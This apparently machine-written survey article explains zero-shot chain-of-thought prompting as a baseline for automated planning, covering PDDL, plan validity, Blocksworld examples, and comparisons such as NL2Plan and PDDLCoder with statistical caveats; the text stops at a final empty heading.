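# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting as a baseline for planning: results, failures and reproducibility

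## What is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and what makes a plan valid?

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The user adds a general instruction to the question, usually "Let's think step by step", and gives no worked examples. Researchers first tried it on arithmetic and logic questions. It has since become a standard baseline in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, because it takes little effort to run. Researchers with a new planning system run the prompt on the same problems to check whether their system does better.

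That check is useful only if everyone agrees on what counts as a working plan. The planning field has a strict, agreed definition of a valid plan, and a program can apply it.

### How the prompt works

In the original version of chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2022, the prompt opened with a few example questions whose answers spelled out every step, and the model imitated the pattern on a new question. Someone had to write those examples for each kind of task. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with one trigger sentence, the same for every task.

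Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting calls the model twice. The first prompt consists of the question, "A:" and the trigger sentence "Let's think step by step." The model responds with its reasoning. The second prompt combines the first prompt, that reasoning and a short phrase to elicit the final answer. The phrase depends on the type of answer needed; for a sum, it is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". In one test question, Sandy grew 6 carrots and Sam grew 3. The first call produced a few short sentences ending in a total of nine carrots, and the second produced only "9". A simple script then takes the first piece of text in the right format, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

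Both calls depend on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Temperature controls how randomly the model draws the next token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and took their results to be deterministic.

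The gains were large for the time. The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The two main tests were MultiArith (600 multi-step arithmetic word problems) and GSM8K (1,319 harder ones). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four prompting methods.

| Method | What the prompt contains | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
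| Direct prompting | The question | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot prompting | Eight examples with bare answers, then the question | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | The question and the trigger sentence | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Eight examples with written-out reasoning, then the question | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved the model's results more than eight solved examples without reasoning did, but less than eight examples with reasoning. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts, while smaller models gained little.

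These numbers are now out of date. Word problems of this kind are also a less exact measure than they seem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout popular benchmarks, enough to hide the mistakes that models still made. After cleaning examples from fifteen benchmarks, they found that the leading models of early 2025 still got some elementary word problems wrong.

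Even in 2022 the gains were uneven. The trigger sentence made little difference on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Some of the larger gains also depended partly on how well the direct prompt was set up. On a yes-or-no puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several flips, accuracy rose from 12.8% with direct prompting to 91.4% with the trigger sentence. But 12.8% is far worse than guessing. When the researchers changed the phrase that draws out the answer to a plain "The answer is", direct prompting scored 53.8%, which cut the improvement by about half. On StrategyQA, another yes-or-no test, the same change eliminated the improvement.

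The wording of the trigger also affects accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tested sixteen triggers on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below using no trigger. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, close to the best trigger. They took it from a robotics project in which a language model wrote step-by-step actions for a robot, and this is about the closest their paper comes to planning.

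None of the 12 datasets in the 2022 paper has a plan as its answer. Five have a number as the answer, four a choice from a list, two a yes or no, and one a short string of letters. The closest to planning is Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which the model reads who holds what at the start, follows a series of swaps and works out who holds what at the end. The trigger sentence raised accuracy on this test from 31.3% to 52.4%. In a planning problem, the model is given the start and the desired end, and has to find the actions that lead from one to the other. The 2022 scores don't show whether the trigger sentence helps with that.

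Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting is easy to apply to planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a zero-shot prompt contains the rules of the domain and the problem to solve, and a one-shot prompt adds an example problem with its plan. Asking the model for only the plan is called direct prompting. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) turns this into zero-shot chain of thought by adding "let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt. The "COT" rows in the 2023 results come from a prompt with a fully annotated example, so they belong with few-shot prompting, though they are easy to mistake for results from the added phrase.

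### What a planning task consists of

A planning task has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Most problems in this literature belong to classical planning, which greatly simplifies the world. According to *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, classical planning assumes that the world is finite and changes only when the single actor does something, that the effects of each action are certain, and that the current state is fully known.

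Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A PDDL task has two parts, a domain and a problem. The domain defines the actions and the kinds of facts that can be true, and it stays the same across problems. The problem specifies the objects, initial state and goal.

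The most common test domain is Blocksworld. There is a table, some blocks and one hand, which can hold one block at a time. The PDDL file *4 Op-blocks world* defines four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another one, and unstack a block from another one. With the variable renamed and the conditions in a different order, which changes nothing, the first of them looks like this:

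```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?b))
               (not (ontable ?b))))
```

The `?b` stands for any block. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear, with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and the three facts that made the action possible are no longer true. Anything the effects leave out stays as it was. A language model usually gets the same rules in English. The prompts in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests built for language models, include the sentence "I can only pick up or unstack a block if my hand is empty."

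A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if the preconditions of every action hold when that action's turn comes. It is valid if it is executable and also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. In symbols, let s₀ be the initial state and let γ(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s, which exists only if the preconditions of a hold in s. For a plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, compute

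s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = γ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ).

The plan is executable if every one of these states exists, and valid if it is executable and sₙ is a goal state. (Nau calls an executable plan "applicable" and a valid plan a "solution".) A valid plan can have any length or cost. Optimality is a separate and harder requirement, met only if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

### One task worked by hand

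Take three blocks, A, B and C. At the start B is on A, and A and C are on the table. B and C are clear, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B and C on A, which makes a tower with C at the top and B at the bottom. This six-action plan is valid:

| Action | Preconditions, all of which hold | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack B from A | B is on A, B is clear, hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
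| 2. Put down B | Hand holds B | A, B and C on the table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand empty | Hand holds A; B and C on the table, both clear |
| 4. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 5. Pick up C | C is on the table, C is clear, hand empty | Hand holds C; A on B; B on the table; A clear |
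| 6. Stack C on A | Hand holds C, A is clear | C on A; A on B; B on the table; C clear; hand empty |

Without its first two actions, the plan is to pick up A, stack A on B, pick up C and stack C on A. It fails at the first action, because picking up A requires A to be clear and B is sitting on it. That leaves no state for the other three actions to act on, so the plan is neither executable nor valid. It can still look convincing on a quick reading, since it names the right blocks, builds the tower from the bottom up and would finish with exactly the two facts in the goal. The same four actions work in the valid plan only because the two actions before them make A clear.

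A plan can also be executable and still not reach the goal. If the plan is to unstack B, put it down, pick up C and stack C on A, every step is legal and half the goal is met, because C is on A. But A still has to go onto B, and it can't be moved until C is taken off again. The two halves of the goal interfere with each other, so the order in which a planner handles them matters.

### Why a plan is harder to get right than a short answer

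In an arithmetic problem only the final number counts, so a model can reason badly and still get it right. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess is right one time in five. A plan is much less likely to be valid by chance. Three blocks and the four kinds of action give 18 concrete actions, and so about 34 million possible sequences of six actions, of which exactly one is valid for the task above.

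Longer plans are also more likely to contain an error. If a model chose each action correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get through six actions without an error about 74% of the time and through twenty about 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why a model that seems to apply the rules well can fail on long plans. The model must also keep track of the state as it changes, because the prompt describes only the initial state.

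Scoring is also difficult because a task usually has more than one valid plan. For example, a plan for the task above could begin by picking up C and putting it straight back down. It would then have eight actions and still be valid. In one *PlanBench* example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan had six actions, while the reference plan had four, because GPT-4 moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Valmeekam and colleagues correctly counted the plan as a success because it reaches the goal. When they asked for an optimal plan instead, the same six actions counted as a failure.

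This is why researchers use a program to check plans. Valmeekam and colleagues observed in the 2023 study that people often give the benefit of the doubt to plausible plans that would not run. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), arguing for automatic validators, pointed out that long plans are too much for a person to check. The usual tool is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which began as support for the third International Planning Competition, where the organisers had several thousand plans to check. VAL takes the domain, the problem and the plan, and simulates the actions one by one, as in the table above. In its simplest mode it only reports whether the plan has failed. It can also report which action failed and which facts would have to change. For the four-action plan above, it would report that A must be clear, but not how to clear it.

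The *PlanBench* prompts lead the language model to write one action per line, and a script translates each line into PDDL so that VAL can check the plan. If the script cannot find a plan in the text, the answer counts as wrong, so a score can include a few formatting failures as well as planning failures. Abdulaziz and Lammich warn that VAL's optimised code makes it hard to confirm that it follows the meaning of PDDL exactly. This is a minor concern for Blocksworld, which is simple enough that anyone can check a verdict by working through the states by hand.

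## Why is it used as a baseline for planning systems?

A success rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a new planning system solves two thirds of its test tasks, the tasks may be easy, or the language model inside the system could perhaps solve most of them without help. Running a baseline on the same tasks shows how much the new parts of the system add.

Different baselines serve different purposes. *Automating the Generation of Prompts* (2023), a study of language models that choose actions in planning domains, includes several. Choosing actions at random sets a minimum standard. All four language-model methods easily beat it, so the models had some usable knowledge of planning. Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions in order of length, shows what brute force can do. ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action, beat it in seven domains. A strong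 classical planner that accepts any valid plan performed best throughout.

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting shows how well the language model can plan on its own. A system that calls the same model dozens of times and doesn't outperform this prompt isn't worth the extra computation.

### Why researchers choose this prompt

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting needs no solved examples, formal model or domain-specific engineering, so it accepts the same input as a system that works from plain text, which few other methods do. *NL2Plan*, by Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), takes a few sentences of ordinary English and returns a plan. Most of the methods they could have compared it with need more than that, and they explained why they ruled out the main candidates.

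| Method | How it works | Why they ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | The model proposes several next steps, rates them and explores the promising ones | The planning version needs examples from the domain and a list of actions, and it did worse than chain-of-thought prompting |
| RAP (Reasoning via Planning) | The model predicts what each action would lead to, and a search procedure uses the predictions to choose | The Blocksworld version needs adaptations and examples made by hand |
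| LLM+P | The model translates the problem into PDDL, and a classical planner solves it | Someone has to supply the PDDL domain |

Each of these methods would have started with help that NL2Plan does not get. LLM+P also has a version that works without a domain file, but Gestrin and colleagues noted that this version had solved no tasks.

Gestrin and colleagues set aside self-consistency, which runs a prompt several times and takes the most common answer, partly because researchers developed it mainly for answering questions. This reason is weaker, since the same is true of zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. A better objection is that the most common plan may be hard to identify when a task has many valid plans, and it may not be valid. Gestrin and colleagues also followed precedent, citing two earlier planning studies that used the same baseline.

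### The NL2Plan comparison

The baseline prompt asks GPT-4 for a plan that would solve the task and adds "Specify each action you wish to take clearly." A description of the domain and the problem follows, and the last line is "Let's think step by step." The published example has no second call to extract an answer, because the response is already a plan. Given a blue block on a red one and the goal of putting the red block on a green one, GPT-4 wrote four correct, numbered steps and then stated that the goal was met. It wrote almost no reasoning apart from the steps.

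The descriptions are short. The Blocksworld text explains that the robot arm can move only one block at a time and can't move a block that is under another one. Unlike many planning prompts, it doesn't list the actions with their preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them. The test therefore measures both how well the model understands a loosely described domain and how well it plans.

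NL2Plan gets the same text and divides the work into six steps. GPT-4 first lists the types of object in the domain, such as trucks and packages, and then arranges them in a hierarchy. It describes the available actions in English, then writes each one in PDDL with its preconditions and effects. In the fifth step it writes the initial state and the goal. Finally, the classical planner LAMA searches for a plan. After each of the first five steps, a second instance of GPT-4 can suggest corrections, and while GPT-4 is writing PDDL an automatic checker looks for errors such as undefined types. Because LAMA is a classical planner, its plans are always valid for the PDDL that GPT-4 wrote, but they can still fail the real task if GPT-4 described it wrongly.

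The test had five groups of three tasks. Besides Blocksworld, there was Tyreworld, in which a robot changes a flat tyre, and Household, in which a one-armed robot does chores. Independent Set Reconfiguration (ISR) is a graph puzzle in which the planner swaps points in and out of a chosen set, and no two points in the set may be neighbours. The fifth group, ISR Assisted, adds a hint about how to model the swaps. Each group has an easy, a medium and a hard task, which need at least four, eight and twelve actions respectively.

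| Task set (three tasks each) | Solved by zero-shot chain of thought | Solved by NL2Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1 | 3 |
| Tyreworld | 1, plus 1 questionable | 2 |
| Household | 0, plus 1 questionable | 1 |
| ISR | 0 | 1 |
| ISR Assisted | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2, plus 2 questionable | 10 |

The questionable plans contain a step that goes against the intent of the domain but that some robots might be able to carry out. Most of the baseline's failures came from actions that break the domain's rules, such as lifting a whole stack of blocks at once. NL2Plan's five failures came mainly from errors in the PDDL, and in two of them it reported finding no plan.

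NL2Plan's extra success took roughly 160 times as many tokens. The baseline used an average of 630 per task, counting both the prompt and the response, while the averages for NL2Plan's five language-model steps add up to about 101,700. Writing the actions in PDDL took 70.8% of NL2Plan's total.

Gestrin and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025. The new version covers seven domains, five of them new and therefore absent from the model's training data. Its abstract reports a different comparison, in which NL2Plan does better than a language model that writes the PDDL files directly with help from a validator. The 2024 baseline lacks both NL2Plan's formal model and its planner. The new comparison shows more clearly whether writing PDDL in stages helps, because both methods write it.

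### How much 15 tasks can show

Two successes in 15 tasks is a success rate of 13%, but another 15 tasks could easily have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty in a small sample. For an observed rate p̂ in n tasks, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the baseline, with p̂ = 2/15 and n = 15, it runs from about 4% to 38%. For NL2Plan's 10 of 15, it runs from about 42% to 85%. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how good either method is.

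A task-by-task comparison gives stronger evidence of which method is better, because NL2Plan and the baseline attempted the same tasks. Both solved two, neither solved five, and NL2Plan alone solved the remaining eight. If the methods were equally good, each of those eight tasks would be equally likely to favour either. By the exact form of McNemar's test, the probability that all eight would favour the same method is then 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. If the baseline's two questionable plans count as successes, NL2Plan alone solved only six tasks, and the probability rises to about 0.03.

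These calculations wrongly treat the tasks as independent. To save money, Gestrin and colleagues ran all of NL2Plan only on the easy task in each set and reused the resulting domain description for the medium and hard ones. One good description of Blocksworld therefore contributed to three successes, and one flawed description of ISR would have made the two harder tasks fail even if GPT-4 had got everything else right. There were only five complete runs. NL2Plan did better in all five sets, so if each set counts as one observation, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. If ISR and ISR Assisted count as one domain, it is about 0.13.

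The hint in ISR Assisted may also have favoured NL2Plan. The baseline got the hint too, but it copies how earlier researchers had modelled the puzzle in PDDL, so it is most useful to a system that writes PDDL. Without ISR Assisted, the count is five tasks to none, with a probability of about 0.06.

Another limit is that the researchers added to some domain descriptions by hand, because the harder Tyreworld and Household tasks need actions and object types that the easy tasks do not. This has little effect on the comparison, since NL2Plan solved only one of the four affected tasks, and the baseline solved it too. Without those four, NL2Plan solved 9 of 11 tasks. The baseline failed eight of those nine and solved no task that NL2Plan failed.

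The model may also have seen some of the test material before. Three of the four domains come from a 2023 study by Lin Guan and colleagues. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of systems that write PDDL, cites later work that found high contamination (leakage into training data) in that study's domains. Both methods used GPT-4 and could have benefited, but remembered PDDL files would help most with writing PDDL, as NL2Plan does. Gestrin and colleagues included ISR because its PDDL version was probably too new and obscure to be in the training data. Without the hint, NL2Plan solved one of the three ISR tasks and the baseline solved none. The 2024 study is good evidence that NL2Plan beat the prompt on these tasks with GPT-4, but much weaker evidence about other domains.

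### How researchers use the baseline in 2026

*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then from asking a language model for a plan in one go to having it write a solver. Language models have also become much better at planning. In a talk abstract for the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, NL2Plan co-author Jendrik Seipp wrote that the latest models beat the strongest classical planners on several test domains. Seipp added that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice.

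In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) found that the simple prompt is now a much stronger competitor. They tested a system that writes PDDL files and repairs them using a validator, a planner and feedback from a language model. They compared it with their own adaptation of NL2Plan and with a single prompt they call COT, on 106 problems from four domains. A simulator checked whether each plan was valid.

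| Model | COT | NL2Plan | PDDLCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 79 | 48 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 21 | 61 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19 | 5 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35b A3b | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt solved 74.5% of the problems and NL2Plan solved 45.3%, the reverse of the 2024 result. With Gemma 4, NL2Plan was far ahead again. Much of the difference comes from formatting. NL2Plan failed to produce valid PDDL syntax for 34 of the 106 problems with DeepSeek and 98 with gpt-oss-120b, but only 6 with Gemma. So a comparison on one model, such as the 2024 comparison on GPT-4, doesn't show which method is better in general.

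PDDLCoder's lead over the prompt with DeepSeek is also uneven. It solved 16 more problems overall, 14 of them in Satellite, a domain about pointing satellites and taking images. The two methods tied on Elevator, and the prompt did slightly better on Ring and Peg, a sorting task that the researchers created for the study, which no model could have memorised. The prompt failed on every problem with more than 100 objects. It used about 9,900 tokens per problem, against about 206,000 for PDDLCoder, so for small problems the baseline gave similar results with about a twentieth of the tokens.

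The published prompt for "COT" is worded as direct prompting. It tells the model that it is an expert at generating plans and explains how to format them, but doesn't instruct it to reason step by step. DeepSeek still wrote an average of 7,410 tokens in response, compared with 893 from Llama 4 Scout on the same problems, which suggests that DeepSeek was reasoning at length anyway.

### What makes the comparison fair

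The baseline and the new system should use the same language model, as in both of these studies. By contrast, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different models in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. They trained a small Llama model to write PDDL and combined it with a classical planner. Together they solved 78.0% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, while GPT-5.2 solved 42.3% by writing plans directly. The researchers warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since the model, the training and the planner all differ. Their tests on a single model are more informative. Before training, the planner could solve only 9.7% of the readable PDDL files that the small Llama model wrote. Training raised this to 80.1%, and feedback from the planner raised it only to 80.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from training, which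 the comparison with GPT-5.2 could not show.

Both methods should also get the same information. *LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that revises its PDDL after trying plans in a simulator. The system's plans ran in that simulator 73% of the time. Plans written directly by leading models ran 0% of the time, but those models had received no feedback from the simulator. LLM+P also scored 0%, even though it had the correct domain files and its plans had passed the ordinary checks. Every competitor scored zero, perhaps because of a mismatch in names or format, so the result is poor evidence that the models couldn't plan.

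Compute is harder to equalise. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) lists it among the threats to the validity of its results. The study gives every method the same number of steps, but also reports tokens and running time because search methods use more tokens. One full NL2Plan run uses as many tokens as about 160 runs of the baseline, although repeating the baseline helps only if there is a way to identify a valid plan among the results. The comparison also depends on how many tasks share a domain. Once NL2Plan has a domain description, a new task takes about 14,400 tokens, which is still 23 times as many as the baseline uses.

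A program should check the plans from both methods in the same way. Gestrin and colleagues describe no validator for the baseline's plans, which GPT-4 wrote in free English, and the "questionable" category shows how much depended on judgement. Another language model is not a safe substitute for a validator, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes using one as difficult and possibly ill-posed. The same study found faults in the reference answers of Google's Natural Plan benchmark, whose trip-planning tasks count a travel day as time spent in both cities. Laule and colleagues used a language model only to translate each plan into the simulator's format, and then ran the plan. When they tested the translator on plans known to be correct, 98.1% still worked after translation.

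Finally, the baseline should be the strongest simple prompt available, since a weak one makes any system look good. With Laule and colleagues' simple prompt, Gemma 4 clearly performed far below its ability. It solved none of the 20 Elevator problems with that prompt, but 85% of them with ISR-LLM, another method in their study, which uses worked examples from Blocksworld and a step in which the model checks its own plan.

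The 2024 comparison may have a milder version of this problem. Every NL2Plan prompt contains at least one worked example, while the baseline has none. Gestrin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 reasons better about actions when it considers them one at a time. A stronger baseline could therefore ask the model to list each action's preconditions and effects before it plans. This would add few tokens and help show how much of NL2Plan's advantage comes from describing the actions carefully and how much from the classical planner.

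## Does step-by-step prompting produce better plans than asking for the plan alone?

Gestrin and colleagues compared zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting with a much larger system, so their results don't show what the instruction to reason step by step contributes. Researchers measure that effect by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the instruction. For models not trained to reason, the results are mixed. The instruction gave almost no benefit in the best-known test, but a more recent one showed gains of 15 to 20 percentage points for three of its four models. Most of the models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

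### Building one stack of blocks

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then leading models, on 261 Blocksworld problems of about the easiest kind. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. With no towers to take apart, a planner only has to find the bottom block, then pick up and stack the others in turn. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, so the problems ranged from 4 actions for three blocks to 38 for twenty. The researchers checked the plans with VAL.

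Besides direct and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the researchers tried five prompts with solved examples. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Prompt | What the examples show | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No examples | 19.1 | 9.96 | 3.83 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | No examples | 21 | 10.34 | 4.98 |
| General examples | Plans for various Blocksworld problems | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.13 |
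| Progression proof | The state before and after each action, and why the action is allowed | 15.3 | 4.59 | 6.89 |
| Universal algorithm | How to take every tower apart and rebuild | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking examples | Plans for building one stack from the table | 18 | 15.7 | 8.81 |
| Stacking prompt | The same, with the reasoning written out | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Adding the instruction solved five more problems with GPT-4-Turbo, one more with Claude 3 Opus and three more with GPT-4. The published figures don't show how many problems each model solved with one prompt but not the other. Even if the instruction never turned a success into a failure, which is the most favourable case for it, the exact McNemar test gives p-values of about 0.06, 1 and 0.25, so no model shows a clear effect. The problem set was still large enough to rule out a big gain. For GPT-4-Turbo, a rough 95% interval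 for the change runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 9.

GPT-4's 3.83% is far below its earlier result on ordinary Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that it solved 210 of 600 (35%) with a direct zero-shot prompt. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), which reused those problems, reports that they had only three to five blocks. The stacking problems are simpler, but many need much longer plans.

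### What worked examples add

The prompts with written-out reasoning range from general to specific. The progression proof could in principle suit any PDDL task. The universal algorithm works for every Blocksworld problem and produces plans at most twice the shortest possible length. The stacking prompt covers only problems like the 261 in the test. More specific prompts take more human work, because someone has to write new examples for each kind of problem.

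With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 solved 59.3% of the problems. Most of that improvement came from the reasoning in the examples, since GPT-4 solved only 8.81% when given the same kind of examples without reasoning. Stechly and colleagues concluded that only the most specific prompt improved results by nearly this much, but their own figures are less clear-cut. With the universal algorithm prompt, GPT-4 solved 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus did better than it did with the stacking prompt (37.1% against 24.5%).

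The progression proof prompt helped much less, and Claude 3 Opus did worse with it than with the direct prompt. A likely reason is that the progression proof shows how to check that an action is allowed, but not how to choose the next one. The two prompts that worked well both give a method for choosing an action.

These gains faded as the stacks grew. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply on taller stacks with every prompt, although the method is the same at any height. In a parallel experiment, the researchers tested each prompt on the full range of problems its method should cover. They found a meaningful improvement only in the narrowest range, where the goal was always a stack in alphabetical order and the model could keep adding the next letter.

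### Why coin flips and letters are different

In the same study, the instruction made a big difference on tasks other than planning. All the scores below are for GPT-4-Turbo, the model that gained only two points on the stacking problems.

| Task | Direct prompting (%) | Zero-shot chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56.38 | 95.71 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 10.00 | 52.54 |
| Single-digit arithmetic | 24.13 | 56.12 |
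| Single-digit arithmetic, with a hint | 45.60 | 42.76 |

The coin task is a longer version of the puzzle that Kojima and colleagues used, with up to 28 people who each flip the coin or leave it alone. In the letter task, the model joins the last letters of up to 20 words. The arithmetic problems are nested expressions with up to 29 operations. The hint that every intermediate result is a single digit nearly doubled the score for direct prompting and eliminated the benefit of the step-by-step instruction. As in the 2022 tests, the gain from the instruction depended on how good the direct prompt was.

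Three differences between these tasks and planning probably matter. One is the form of the answer. A direct answer to the coin question is a single word, so the step-by-step instruction lets the model write down the coin's state after each person. A plan is already a list of steps, which a model writes out even when asked for the plan alone. The instruction can still add useful reasoning about the state or the goal, but a model may write very little of it, as GPT-4 did in the NL2Plan example.

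The coin problem also lists its steps in order and involves only one changing fact, whereas a planner has to choose the steps. The choice is easy in the stacking problems, but the model still has to work out the order from the goal. It is also less likely to get a plan right by luck, because two illegal actions don't cancel out the way two miscounted flips do.

A broader survey fits this explanation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct prompting from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also ran tests that separated setting up a solution from carrying it out, and found that chain of thought mainly helps with carrying it out. The coin task requires only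 that second step, whereas in planning a model first has to decide what to do.

Sprague and colleagues note that chat models often reason step by step without being told to. If a model does this when given the direct prompt, the comparison will show little difference between the two prompts. They therefore checked that their direct prompts led to an answer early in the response.

### Comparisons on other planning tasks

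*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a gain. The study tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 40 solvable tasks, eight from each of five domains. Three domains were standard: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The researchers created the other two, about assigning internet traffic to servers and hospital patients to beds, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Each model was given an English description of every action's requirements and effects. The plan validator VAL checked the plans against a PDDL version that the models were not given. Each model attempted each task once with each prompt, at temperature zero.

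| Model | Valid plans, direct (%) | Valid plans, zero-shot chain of thought (%) | Executable plans, direct (%) | Executable plans, zero-shot chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 62.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 27.5 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed with the direct prompt, and failed one that it had solved. GPT-4o-mini gained six and lost none. Taken separately, these results have p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03. But the study made 20 such comparisons, because it also tested four other prompting strategies, and some could look significant by chance. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, none of the gains is statistically significant. Correcting only for the four comparisons in the table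 would still give the strongest result a p-value of about 0.09. With 40 tasks, a gain had to reach 25 percentage points to remain significant after the study's correction, so the study could easily miss a real improvement of 15 or 20 points.

When Flash-Lite reasoned first, its success rate barely changed, but its share of executable plans fell from 45% to 27.5%, so more of its plans contained an illegal action.

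Newer models, more varied tasks and different prompting could each help explain why these gains are so much larger than those on the stacking problems. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues kept the original two-call method, so a model could draft a plan in the first call and revise it in the second. This took about three times as many tokens as direct prompting. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

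Step-by-step prompting can also help on small problems but hurt on larger ones. Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, asked GPT-4o for plans with and without written thoughts between the actions. On 260 small tasks from 13 domains, the thoughts raised the number solved from 100 to 125, averaged over five runs. On 80 larger tasks from four domains, the number fell from 29 to 17. In Visitall, where a robot has to visit every square of a grid, it fell from 9 to 2 out of 20. Both prompts included one solved example, so these results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot prompting.

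Zero-shot chain of thought has shown no clear benefit in travel planning. In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo all the information it needed for 1,000 trips and asked for itineraries that met every constraint, such as the budget and the minimum stay at each hotel. Direct prompting succeeded on six trips (0.6%) and zero-shot chain of thought on four (0.4%), too few to show whether one prompt is better. With chain of thought, the itineraries met more of the individual common-sense constraints (64.4%, up from 59.5%), but slightly fewer itineraries met all of them (2.3%, down from 2.7%). GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 4.4% of the trips with direct prompting, but the researchers didn't test it with zero-shot chain of thought.

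In *TravelEval*, a later benchmark with 1,150 travel requests, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored itineraries on 22 measures, including cost, route and use of time. More elaborate prompting did not consistently improve the results, and GPT-4o performed worse overall with zero-shot chain of thought. The same model family gained 20 points in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, so the effect of the instruction depends on the task as well as the model. The two studies also measure different things, since a valid itinerary can lose marks in *TravelEval* for a roundabout route.

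### No general procedure, or models that were too weak?

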